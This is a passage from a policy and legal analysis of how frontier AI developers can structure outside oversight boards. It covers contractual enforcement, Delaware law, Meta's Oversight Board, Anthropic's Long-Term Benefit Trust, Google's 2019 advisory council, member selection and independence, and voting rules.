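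Meta's commitment to follow the board's binding decisions is weaker than the word "binding" suggests. In the trust agreement, Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. The charter is firmer and requires Meta to implement them unless doing so could break the law, but under the trust agreement, the trustees use the charter as a guideline. If Meta refused to carry out a ruling, the LLC would have the clearest case because it has a contract with Meta, while the user whose post was at stake would have a much weaker one. No court seems to have tested any of this, probably because restoring or removing a post has little effect on Meta.

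### When a court would enforce a contract

Schuett and colleagues argue that a company that breaks its contract with a board would typically only have to pay compensation, while a board could typically enforce rights that come from special shares or the company's charter. This fairly summarizes the starting point in American and English law, but they are too pessimistic about well-drafted contracts and leave out how little some shareholder rights cover.

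Courts can order a party to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. They usually do so only if money would be an inadequate substitute and the promise is precise enough for a judge to tell whether the party has kept it. The judge also weighs whether the order would be fair. In 2001, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meat processor IBP after Tyson tried to back out. In some other legal systems, such as Germany's, performance is the normal remedy.

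An oversight body has a strong argument that money would be an inadequate remedy. If a developer releases a dangerous model without the required review, the body itself loses nothing, so its compensation might be close to zero. A developer that only had to pay compensation could break the contract almost for free. The harm would fall on the public, who usually cannot sue over a contract they did not sign.

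Courts can usually enforce a promise not to do something more easily than a promise to run a good programme. A judge can easily tell whether a company released a model before handing over its test results, but enforcing a promise to "cooperate in good faith on safety" would require the judge to supervise the company's safety work for months, which courts try to avoid.

If the sample mandate in the previous section were part of a contract with a separate legal entity, a founder could add this clause:

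> 6. If the Company breaches clauses 2 to 4, or is about to, the Board may ask a court to order it to comply. The Company accepts that money would not be an adequate remedy and shall pay the Board's reasonable legal costs.

Delaware judges give weight to such clauses but make the final decision themselves. The clause also helps only if the board can reach a court in time. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. The 30 days' notice in the sample mandate would give the board time to ask a court for a temporary order.

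Shareholders have a quicker remedy for some disputes. If a company refuses to recognise a director whom a trust has validly elected, the trust can ask the Court of Chancery to decide the dispute in a fast-track case. But a trust that only has the right to elect directors cannot itself stop a particular release. The directors it elects would have to do that, and they might disagree with the trustees. A contract can address the release directly, but it is less certain what a court will order. A founder who can manage the complexity should consider using both a trust and a contract.

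### What Delaware law allows a company to promise

A developer's directors may lack the legal power to give an outside board all the authority it wants. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board of directors manages the company or oversees its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors may sign contracts that restrict the company, such as a loan agreement with conditions, but they may not sign away so much of their judgment that they no longer really govern.

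The Court of Chancery applied this rule in February 2024 to the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before selling shares to the public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement requiring its directors to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of decision, which covered nearly everything important the directors could do. The court held the consent requirements invalid, but said the bank could have lawfully achieved most of the same result through its charter or a special class of preferred stock.

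Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since August 1, 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a company to promise current or prospective shareholders, by contract, that it will not take specified actions without the approval of named people or bodies. The contract may not contain anything that would be illegal in the company's charter, and the directors still owe their fiduciary duties.

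In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment because the shareholder had sued too late. The agreement was at most voidable, so it stood unless someone challenged it in time. The court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a), so the limit on contracts outside the new section remains uncertain.

That uncertainty matters for an outside board that owns no shares, because section 122(18) covers only contracts with shareholders. A contract that lets such a board rule on individual posts would probably survive a challenge because it resembles ordinary outsourcing. Giving the board a veto over any new model is riskier, since releasing models is a frontier developer's main business and the veto would take a large part of the decision-making away from the directors.

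A founder has three ways to reduce this risk:

- The outside board can become a shareholder. Section 122(18) sets no minimum holding, so one share might be enough.
- An existing shareholder can sign the contract and name the outside board as the body whose approval the company needs. The contract should also let the outside board enforce it, or everything will depend on that shareholder's willingness to sue.
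- The company can write the power into its charter. Section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to assign directors' powers to other people, who then take on the corresponding duties.

A charter provision is the safest of these but the hardest to obtain, because shareholders normally have to approve the amendment. A company could amend its charter before it brings in outside investors. Special shares offer similar protection, because Delaware gives each class of shareholders a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm the rights of its shares.

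### One board for several companies

One outside board could serve several developers. It would see more cases and spread its costs, and no single client could close it by leaving. It could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since a rule that delayed one developer would delay its rivals too. Noah Feldman, one of the Oversight Board's architects, sketched a review board of this kind for the AI industry in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *On the Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*.

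The trust behind Meta's board allows other companies to join. Its purpose covers content on "one or more online platforms", and any other company that put property into the trust would commit, as Meta did, to follow the board's rulings. Yet after the board's first five years, no other platform had hired it, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. Any AI developer that joined would need new terms, because the trust's purpose is limited to governing online content and does not include testing models for dangerous capabilities.

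The board has nevertheless turned to AI. In July 2026 it published research on whether leading models restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described this research as part of an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. On October 1 the board addressed an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

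*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), an essay published by Just Security in September, draws on Suzanne Nossel's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not act on a temptation he foresaw. A developer's legal documents need to bind it in a similar way. If the developer can rewrite them alone, it can still change its mind when a review becomes expensive.

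Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's earlier argument that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. They propose minimum terms for an AI oversight body. Its funding should be irrevocable, and its members should serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. It should publish reasoned decisions, and the company should have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations.

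These are sensible terms, and a shared board could put them into its contract with each developer. But the list does not specify who could sue a company or what the court should order. Yoshino, Lemos and Nossel also have an interest in the reputation of the kind of board they recommend. Their strongest evidence is that Meta has complied with the board's content rulings, but a company that does so might still disobey an order to hold back an AI model worth billions of dollars.

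A shared board would face several problems that Meta's board does not:

- Developers would have to show unreleased models to people who also see their competitors' models. The contracts would need strict confidentiality rules, and perhaps separate review teams.
- US antitrust law might treat an agreement among competitors to delay products as an illegal restraint on competition. A board that decided each case separately, without the developers coordinating, would carry less risk, but it would still need legal advice or a statutory exemption.
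- A developer could leave after an unfavourable ruling. A long notice period would help, especially if it continued to cover models already under review.
- A mistake by the board could affect every developer it served.

Legislation could stop developers from withdrawing from oversight. Google has proposed an industry-wide body to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing models in the United States. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the proposal does not settle how to finance the body or whether developers must give it access to their models. An article in Just Security instead favours several overlapping checks, including oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. That would make one body's mistakes less damaging, though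 a founder would still have to decide which bodies could bind a company.

### Matching the form to the aim

A founder can combine forms. For example, a developer might use a management committee for daily work, a committee of directors for release decisions, and an outside body with contractual rights against the company. The table lists a suggested starting point for each aim.

| Main aim | Form to start with | Provision to add | Main weakness |
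|---|---|---|---|
| Quick advice from people who know the models | Management committee | A direct line to the directors | Senior managers can abolish it |
| Authority to decide on releases within the company | Committee of directors | A written delegation that the full board can change only by supermajority | It depends on staff for information |
| Public rulings on individual cases | Purpose trust that owns a service company | A contract that allows court orders and sets deadlines for information | Rulings may come too late |
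| Lasting influence over the company's direction | Trust holding special shares | A separate vote on changes to the trust's rights | It acts only through directors |
| Control by a body with a charitable mission | Nonprofit parent | Directors who have no stake in the company | Employees and investors can still force a reversal |
| A veto over a few specified actions | Right in the charter, held through a special share | A right to notice before each action | Investors may refuse to accept it |
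| The same rules for several developers | Outside nonprofit with matching contracts | A long notice period, confidentiality rules and antitrust advice | Developers can leave unless a law requires them to stay |

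## Giving an outside trust the power to elect directors

An outside body can influence a company by choosing its directors, without ruling on individual decisions. The main example among frontier developers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. The trust's terms changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so older descriptions of it can be wrong in important details.

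### How the trust gets its power

Anthropic created the trust's special stock, called Class T, when it closed its Series C fundraising round in 2023. The trust originally held 1,000 of these shares. On September 17, 2026, the company merged them into one, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust cannot sell the share and receives no profits from it, and the share has no expiry date.

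The share works as follows:

1. The trustees choose a candidate and vote the share as a unit, so a trustee who disagrees cannot cast part of the vote for someone else.
2. The candidate joins the board of directors as a "Class T director".
3. That director votes on the board's decisions, including whether to keep the chief executive.
4. If the trustees lose confidence in a Class T director, they can generally remove that person and elect another.

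Like every director of a public benefit corporation, a Class T director must weigh Anthropic's public purpose alongside profit, and does not take orders from the trustees. In most such corporations, ordinary shareholders elect the directors, and a director who sacrifices profit for the purpose may lose the next election. A Class T director is instead elected by trustees who have no financial stake in the director's decisions.

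The trust's share of the board grew as Anthropic reached milestones based on time and funding, as Anthropic explained when it announced the design. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Phasing in the power presumably made it easier for investors to accept, but for almost three years the trust could not elect enough directors to outvote the rest of the board.

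The trust has five trustee positions. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

Four of the five positions were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

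### The terms before the listing

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, published on October 7 by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's charter as it stood before the listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four board seats, and the fourth was vacant.

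The vacancy had existed since Jay Kreps resigned in May. So for more than four months the trust had a right to a majority of the board but had elected only three of the six directors in office. If those three had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could not forbid the transfer themselves, but the notice would give them time to raise it with their directors.

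Converting Class T into ordinary shares, which would end the trust's special rights, required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. But the trust agreement also had "failsafe" provisions, which Anthropic described in 2023, that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages at the time.

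### The terms after the listing

Anthropic completed the sale of its shares on November 20 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before offering shares to the public, had set out the new arrangement. The seven co-founders together control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares the company issues. The public can buy Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%.

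The founders' 50.1% does not apply to the seats that the trust fills. Shareholders elect the other three directors in general votes, which the founders can decide alone if they agree. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This structure makes a hostile takeover slower.

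The trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who completes its majority and could hold the deciding vote. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this fourth director cannot take office or be removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which acts as a check on the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of the board, and the exemption helps Amodei serve on the committee.

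Employees may play a part in this check. Anthropic gives them Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. His reading would be consistent with Ortutay's if the committee could put a disputed appointment or removal to an employee vote. This power would be weaker than a veto, because the employees might support the trust.

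Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce it. Other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

Few investors could meet this threshold. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no general votes, so they probably do not count. By a rough calculation from the published share numbers, 10% of the Class A shares would cost $90 billion to $100 billion at the listing price. Nobody who first bought shares in the listing can qualify before November 2027.

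Several parties must still agree to any change in the arrangement. If the Class T share passed to someone who wasn't committed to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could elect directors who interpret those provisions very differently.

The main differences are:

| Term | Before the listing | After the listing |
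|---|---|---|
| Seats the trust fills | Four of seven | Three alone, and a fourth subject to the check by the nominating committee |
| Who elects the other three directors | Common shareholders elect two and preferred shareholders one | Shareholders with general votes, of which the founders hold 50.1% |
| Who could decide an evenly divided vote | The chief executive | The director in the fourth trust seat, if it is filled |
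| Trust agreement | Unpublished | Public since October 26, 2026 |
| Outside shareholders who can enforce it | A large enough group, with the percentage unpublished | A group with 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year |

### A contested release under these rules

If Anthropic's executives want to release a model and the trustees believe its safeguards are inadequate, the trustees can warn the executives and directors, but they have no general power to stop the release.

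The trustees do have a say in one situation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written safety framework, requires a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the report's assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, both the trust and the board of directors must approve the report.

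In that case the trustees could withhold approval, and Anthropic would break its own policy by going ahead. But the executives might argue that the exception does not apply because their case rests mainly on the model's safeguards. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the approvals it needs. A founder should give that task to someone other than the executives who want the release.

If the exception does not apply, the trustees have to rely on the directors. Imagine that the three directors whom the trust elects alone propose to stop the release, and the three whom the founders' votes elected oppose them. The result depends on the fourth trust seat:

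- If its director supports the proposal, the board stops the release by 4–3.
- If its director opposes the proposal, the release goes ahead. The trust could replace its other three directors, but that would not add a vote to its side. It would need to replace the fourth director, and the nominating committee could refuse. If the dispute then went to the employees, they would have the last word.
- If the seat is empty, the vote is 3–3. Under the earlier charter the chief executive would break the tie. Without such a rule, a tied proposal fails under Delaware's usual voting rules, and the executives can release the model because nobody has withdrawn their authority to do so.

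A tied 3–3 vote would block a model's release if the company needed the board's approval, but would allow it if executives could proceed unless the board intervened. A founder should decide which rule applies before arguing over how many seats the trust will have.

A board seat could also stay empty until after the dispute is over. The trustees can nominate someone, but the committee could reject the candidate or take weeks to reply, and by then the model might already be in use.

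With only four in office, the trustees could also split 2–2 on whether to replace a director, and the director would stay. They would need a majority to appoint a fifth trustee, so the same disagreement could keep them from adding a tie-breaking vote.

A company that wanted to avoid these problems could add the following terms to its charter:

> 1. The Trust may elect and remove the directors in its reserved seats without anyone else's consent.
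> 2. If a reserved seat has been empty for 30 days, the chair of the Trust must appoint an interim director, who serves until the trustees elect a permanent one.
> 3. While a reserved seat is empty, the chief executive has no casting vote, and the Company may not release a new model unless a majority of the directors in office approves it.

The third term prevents executives from benefiting from a vacancy. Investors might object that the trustees could delay a release by leaving their own seat empty, but the 30-day limit would keep such a delay short. Investors would probably object more to the first term, because it removes the check that Anthropic added to the fourth seat. A compromise would give the nominating committee ten days to reject a candidate for listed reasons, such as a conflict of interest.

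### How independent the trustees are

Supporters value the trustees' lack of financial interest in Anthropic. A director who owns shares could lose a lot of money by delaying a model, while a trustee's income should not depend on the launch. As a shareholder, the trust can also go to court to defend its right to elect directors.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of the pressure such a structure might resist. Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so far above the company's estimated value that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also consider the effect on the public. At Anthropic, trustees who would gain nothing from a sale would also have elected most of the directors.

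Critics doubt that the trustees are as independent of the founders as they are of the investors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

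Trustees now choose their own successors, which reduces the founders' direct influence. But trustees may prefer candidates who agree with them, so the founders' first choices could matter for a long time. Trustees must also give notice before an appointment, which lets the company comment on candidates, although this is much weaker than a veto.

Cuéllar's move from the trust to an executive job points to another problem, which is that a trustee with no shares may still hope for a well-paid position at the company. There is no evidence that such a hope affected his work as a trustee, but a founder could remove the temptation by barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust.

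Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees' main experience is in global health, national security, economics and physics, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the fields of expertise it intends the trust to have. Trustees can hire advisers, and someone who has run a central bank may be better than a machine-learning researcher at judging directors. But when the trust decides whether a director has misjudged a dangerous model, at least one trustee should be able to question the technical evidence without relying on Anthropic's staff.

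### Secrecy and the lack of direct control

Until October 2026, outsiders could not check how strong the trust's rights were. Loops suspected that the unpublished agreement let shareholders dissolve the trust and asked Anthropic to release it. On October 22, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), similarly criticized the undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later.

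The filing resolves the complaint about the trust agreement, but it came roughly three years after Anthropic began describing the trust as a safeguard. Another private company that copied the design could likewise keep its agreement secret until it sold shares to the public. Publishing the agreement at the start would let employees and outside lawyers find weaknesses before anyone had to rely on it.

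The trustees' lack of direct control is harder to fix because it is part of the design. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

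Supporters can reply that directors know they may lose their seats, so they might listen to the trustees long before a dispute. Choosing directors also gives the trust influence over matters that no list of vetoes would cover, such as who becomes the next chief executive. Trustees who meet only occasionally may also be poorly placed to decide whether a particular model is ready.

These arguments are reasonable for long-term questions about the company's direction. They are much weaker for a release planned for next week, because the trustees would have to learn about the problem, agree on a response and find a new director in time. There seems to be no public case of the trust removing a director over safety, so it is hard to know how much the threat of removal influences anyone.

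## Appointing and removing members

The founders of an oversight body have to decide who chooses its first members, who chooses their successors, and how members can lose their seats.

### Choosing the first members

A company's directors can appoint the first members themselves, as Axon's did, or the company can set up a temporary formation committee to find and appoint them. Schuett and colleagues think such a committee is often advisable, because selecting members takes time and expertise, and a bad choice at this stage can destroy the board.

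Meta's Oversight Board has been cited as an example of a board chosen by a separate selection committee, but Meta, then called Facebook, rejected that idea. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that people proposed such a committee at all six of the company's regional workshops. Facebook replied that it wanted to avoid selecting one board to select another. Instead, it picked a few co-chairs, who then chose the other members jointly with the company.

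Facebook was right that the company has to start the process, but the company can still give up much of its influence. For example, it could ask a university, a professional society and a civil-society group to name one member each to a five-member committee, and fill the other two seats with a company director and an employee elected by the staff. The company would choose the three organisations but not the people they name, and its own two representatives could not outvote the other three members.

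### Google's council of 2019

Google did not use such a formation committee for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. On March 26, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced eight members and four meetings for that year. The members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; the AI researcher Joanna Bryson; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

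Google did not publish its criteria for selecting council members. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) reported that the company told her it wanted people who knew things its staff did not, came from varied backgrounds, and would criticise it bluntly but also listen and change their minds. These criteria are sensible, but the public learned of them only after the council had closed.

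Most of the objections concerned James. Google employees wrote an open letter calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and arguing that AI does the most harm to people who already face discrimination. According to Common Dreams' *Google Urged to Boot 'Anti-LGBTQ and Anti-Immigrant' Right-Winger From AI Ethics Council* (2019), the employees said that the person who took credit for appointing her had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". Gibbens was also contentious, because her company worked for the defence industry and the protest over Project Maven was still recent.

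Acquisti withdrew on March 30. The letter appeared on April 1, and MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it by that evening. Floridi had not known in advance who else would be on the council. He backed the campaign against James but stayed on to argue with her, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

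MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, said it was a huge mistake not to tell the members who they would be working with. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its criteria.

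Probably neither step would have saved the council. If Acquisti had known the other names, he could have declined in private, but employees would still have objected to James. Published criteria would have helped Google defend her appointment but would not have made it acceptable to the employees. Showing a shortlist to employees and affected groups before inviting anyone would have been the step most likely to work, because Google would have heard the objections while it could still change the list.

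MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have included James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics. If so, Google might have ignored the results of a consultation, and only a formation committee with the final say on members could have changed the outcome.

Consultation also has drawbacks. Some good candidates will not want colleagues and strangers to debate their records, and an organised campaign could block anyone with strong opinions. Bryson opposed shunning James and would have tried to persuade her in meetings. A formation committee should therefore consider the reasons for an objection as well as the number of signatures.

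### Choosing successors

Once a board exists, it can choose its own new members. Schuett and colleagues favour this because a company that controls appointments can gradually change the board's direction. The company could wait for a critic's term to end and then appoint someone more agreeable, without having to dismiss anyone.

Members of Meta's board choose new members, subject to an outside check, under bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025). A committee of members interviews candidates, including people the public has suggested through an online portal. The full board then votes on each candidate. The individual managers of the board's service company have 30 days to appoint or reject those who win a majority.

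When board members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, a shared mistake can outlast the people who first made it, and nobody outside the board can replace members who do poor work. The portal at Meta's board widens the pool of candidates, but the members still decide whom to interview. The managers provide some accountability, but Meta appoints the trustees above them, so this check is not completely independent of the company.

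Self-appointment is still the better choice for a board that sometimes has to oppose the company, because the company has a reason to weaken the board whenever the two disagree about a valuable product. A founder can reduce the drawbacks by letting outsiders fill a minority of the seats. On a board of nine, the members might fill six seats and three outside organisations might fill one each, provided those organisations receive no money from the company.

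### Size and expertise

Existing boards range from Anthropic's trust, which has five positions, to Meta's board, which had 22 members when Schuett and colleagues compared boards in 2023. A larger board can handle more cases, examine them in more detail and include a wider range of people. But qualified members are hard to find, and a large group has more trouble reaching agreement, especially if a decision needs a supermajority. Small boards are more vulnerable to conflicts of interest, since one compromised member has a fifth of the votes on a board of five but a twentieth on a board of 20.

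Schuett and colleagues suggest that the number of members should grow with the workload. A larger board can handle more cases but may find it harder to agree. Meta's board reduces this problem by deciding most cases in panels of five. Facebook set a minimum of 11 members so that two panels could work at once, and expected the board to grow to about 40. Some of the people it consulted thought 40 was too few for the number of cases, while others thought a board that large would be unmanageable. In 2026 the board had about 20 members.

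A frontier developer releases a major model every few months, so its board has far fewer decisions to make and does not need panels. Seven to nine members would probably be enough. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board of seven could have a chair and two people from each field, so it would still have someone who understands the test results if one member had to step aside because of a conflict of interest.

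Google's council had only one philosopher. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, compared the council to one on AI law with a single lawyer. Bryson replied that it was an advisory council on technology, not an ethics board, and that its members were supposed to know different things. Who is right depends on what Google wanted the council to do.

Senior people may find it easier to influence executives and get information, which matters most on a board that can only advise. Famous members can also bring publicity, but they may have little time for the work.

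The employees' letter asked Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions. But many of the people Facebook consulted did not want members to act as advocates for particular groups, since no board could represent billions of users. A small board can appoint people with direct experience of the harms it deals with, but it should also take evidence from affected groups that have no seat.

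### A test of independence

A rule that members must be "independent" is of little use unless two people applying it to the same candidate would reach the same answer. The following test covers the most common ties:

| Tie | Rules the candidate out | Acceptable if the candidate discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings | The candidate or someone in their household owns shares or options in the company or a competing developer | They own such shares only through a broad index fund |
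| Customer ties | The candidate's employer, department or laboratory got more than 5% of its income from the company in any of the past three years, or its main product depends on the company's models | The employer has a smaller contract or grant, and the member sits out decisions that affect it |
| Past employment | The candidate worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative works there now | The candidate left the company more than three years ago |
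| Seats on two boards | The candidate is a director of the company, a competing developer or a major investor, or sits on a competitor's oversight body | The candidate sits on the board of an unrelated organisation |

The three-year and 5% limits resemble Nasdaq's rules for independent directors. Nasdaq does not disqualify directors for owning shares, because its rules mainly concern independence from management. A safety board must also be independent of shareholders, who may profit from an early release.

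The customer test has to include the candidate's own department. Suppose the company provides 1% of a university's income but half the funding for one professor's laboratory. The professor would pass a test applied only to the university, even though her research depends on the company.

The rule in the last row keeps people from having to check their own decisions. This problem arises at OpenAI, where some directors sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it controls. A board that serves several developers would need an exception to the rule for its work with those developers' other oversight bodies.

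Meta's board has a stricter rule on employment. Under its code of conduct, any past job at Meta counts as a conflict of interest, however long ago it ended. For a frontier developer, the same rule would probably exclude too many people, because few outsiders understand how these companies work.

The code also requires members to report conflicts that arise later and withdraw from the cases affected. The board generally does not publish the names of members who withdraw, and it keeps the names of panel members secret for their safety. An AI board whose members face no threats to their safety should publish every withdrawal. A founder should also avoid copying the rule that Meta must consent to changes to the code's section on conflicts. Meta may not withhold consent unreasonably, but a company should have no say in how strictly its overseers define independence.

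### Terms and working time

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. Facebook first proposed a limit of two terms. Some of the people it consulted thought three years was too long for a fast-changing field, while others thought members would need more time to learn the work. The company settled on a limit of three terms to retain experience, and staggered the appointments so that members would not all leave together. According to the board, co-chairs can hold that post for only six years, and two of the original co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, have completed their terms in it.

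If terms are renewable, a member who wants another term may avoid offending whoever grants it. Meta's board deals with this by automatically renewing members who want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts. A single term of five or six years would also remove the pressure, but a weak member would stay longer.

The time members give varies even more than the length of their terms. Google planned to spend a whole day on its facial recognition policy. Bryson said this was at least a quarter of the time it expected from each member, which implies at most about four days' work in the year. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with informal contact between meetings. Members of Meta's board work part-time, which Schuett and colleagues define as around 15 to 20 hours a week.

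The sample mandate for an advisory board gave it 20 days to review a release. A member who works one or two hours a week would have three to six hours in that time, barely enough to read a long safety report. A member who works 15 to 20 hours a week would have 43 to 57 hours and could also question the staff who ran the tests. A board that reviews releases therefore needs part-time members, or members who agree to set aside several days before each release, and neither arrangement is realistic without pay.

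### Removing members

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. These requirements prevent a small faction from removing a member and prevent a majority from removing someone who is merely unpopular. The researchers would never allow removal for the substance of a decision, because members who could lose their seats for opposing a release would have a reason to approve it.

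These protections make careful appointments more important. Under such rules, Google's council could not have removed James for opinions that were public when the company chose her.

Facebook's first draft let the company remove members who broke the terms of their appointment. After objections, Facebook gave this power to the trustees. Under the current bylaws, two-thirds of the other members can vote to remove someone for violating the code of conduct. The service company's individual managers must approve the removal, with the trustees' consent. The bylaws forbid removing members for their decisions about content.

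This protection has two gaps. First, the managers can also remove a member without a board vote if they find a violation and the trustees consent. Second, under the code, any breach of a member's confidentiality agreements is a violation, including agreements with Meta. A member who warned the public about a danger could lose their seat for breaching confidentiality when the real objection was to the warning. There seems to be no public case of this at Meta's board, but the temptation to remove someone this way would be greater at an AI developer, where most of the evidence about a model's risks is confidential.

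A founder could close both gaps with a clause like this:

> A member may lose their seat before their term ends only if two-thirds of the other members find, after a hearing, that the member has seriously breached the code of conduct or can no longer do the work. Nobody may remove a member, or refuse to renew a term, because of the member's votes, advice or dissent. Reporting a risk to the board of directors or a public authority does not breach confidentiality.

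### Early signs of failure

Most of these problems leave traces before they cause a crisis:

| Problem | Early sign |
|---|---|
| The company controls the first appointments | The formation committee has never rejected a candidate whom the company wanted |
| Staff or the public will not accept a member | Candidates ask who else will serve and get no answer, or withdraw once they see the list |
| The board has become a closed circle | Most new members have worked with a current member, and nobody suggested by the public gets an interview |
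| Members have undisclosed ties | Nobody reports a conflict of interest for a year, although several members work in the industry |
| The board is too large | Members postpone decisions, or a few people settle them before the meeting |
| The board is too small | One absence leaves nobody who can interpret the safety tests |
| Members have too little time | They approve reports at the same meeting at which they first see them |
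| Critics are losing their protection | Complaints about a member's conduct begin soon after that member opposes a release |

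## Setting voting thresholds, quorum and rules for dissent

When members of a safety board disagree about whether a model is ready for release, the voting rules determine whose view prevails. Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all boards to decide by voting. A very high threshold or quorum (the number of members who must be present) makes a board cautious if the company needs its approval, but makes it hard for the board to block anything if the company can proceed unless the board objects.

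The table shows the choices that most affect who holds power. The three researchers' 2023 preprint lists all of them except the casting vote.

| Choice | Main options | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More votes than any other option, more than half, two-thirds, or all | The rules do not specify whether to count all members, those present or only votes cast |
| Quorum | Any number from one member to all of them | A few members decide everything, or a few absentees block everything |
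| Right to vote | All members, only a committee's members, or outside experts for one decision | An expert whom the company suggested tips a close vote |
| Weight of votes | Equal, or more for some members or on some issues | One member dominates |
| Abstentions | Always, sometimes or never | Members avoid responsibility for hard decisions |
| Proxies | Always, only in cases such as illness, or never | Someone votes without hearing the discussion |
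| Casting vote | The chair breaks ties, or a tied proposal fails | Whoever chooses the chair gains an extra vote |
| Remote voting | In person, by video, by post or through an app | Members vote without questioning each other |
| Calling a meeting | The company, the chair, or a set number of members | The company prevents a vote by not calling one |

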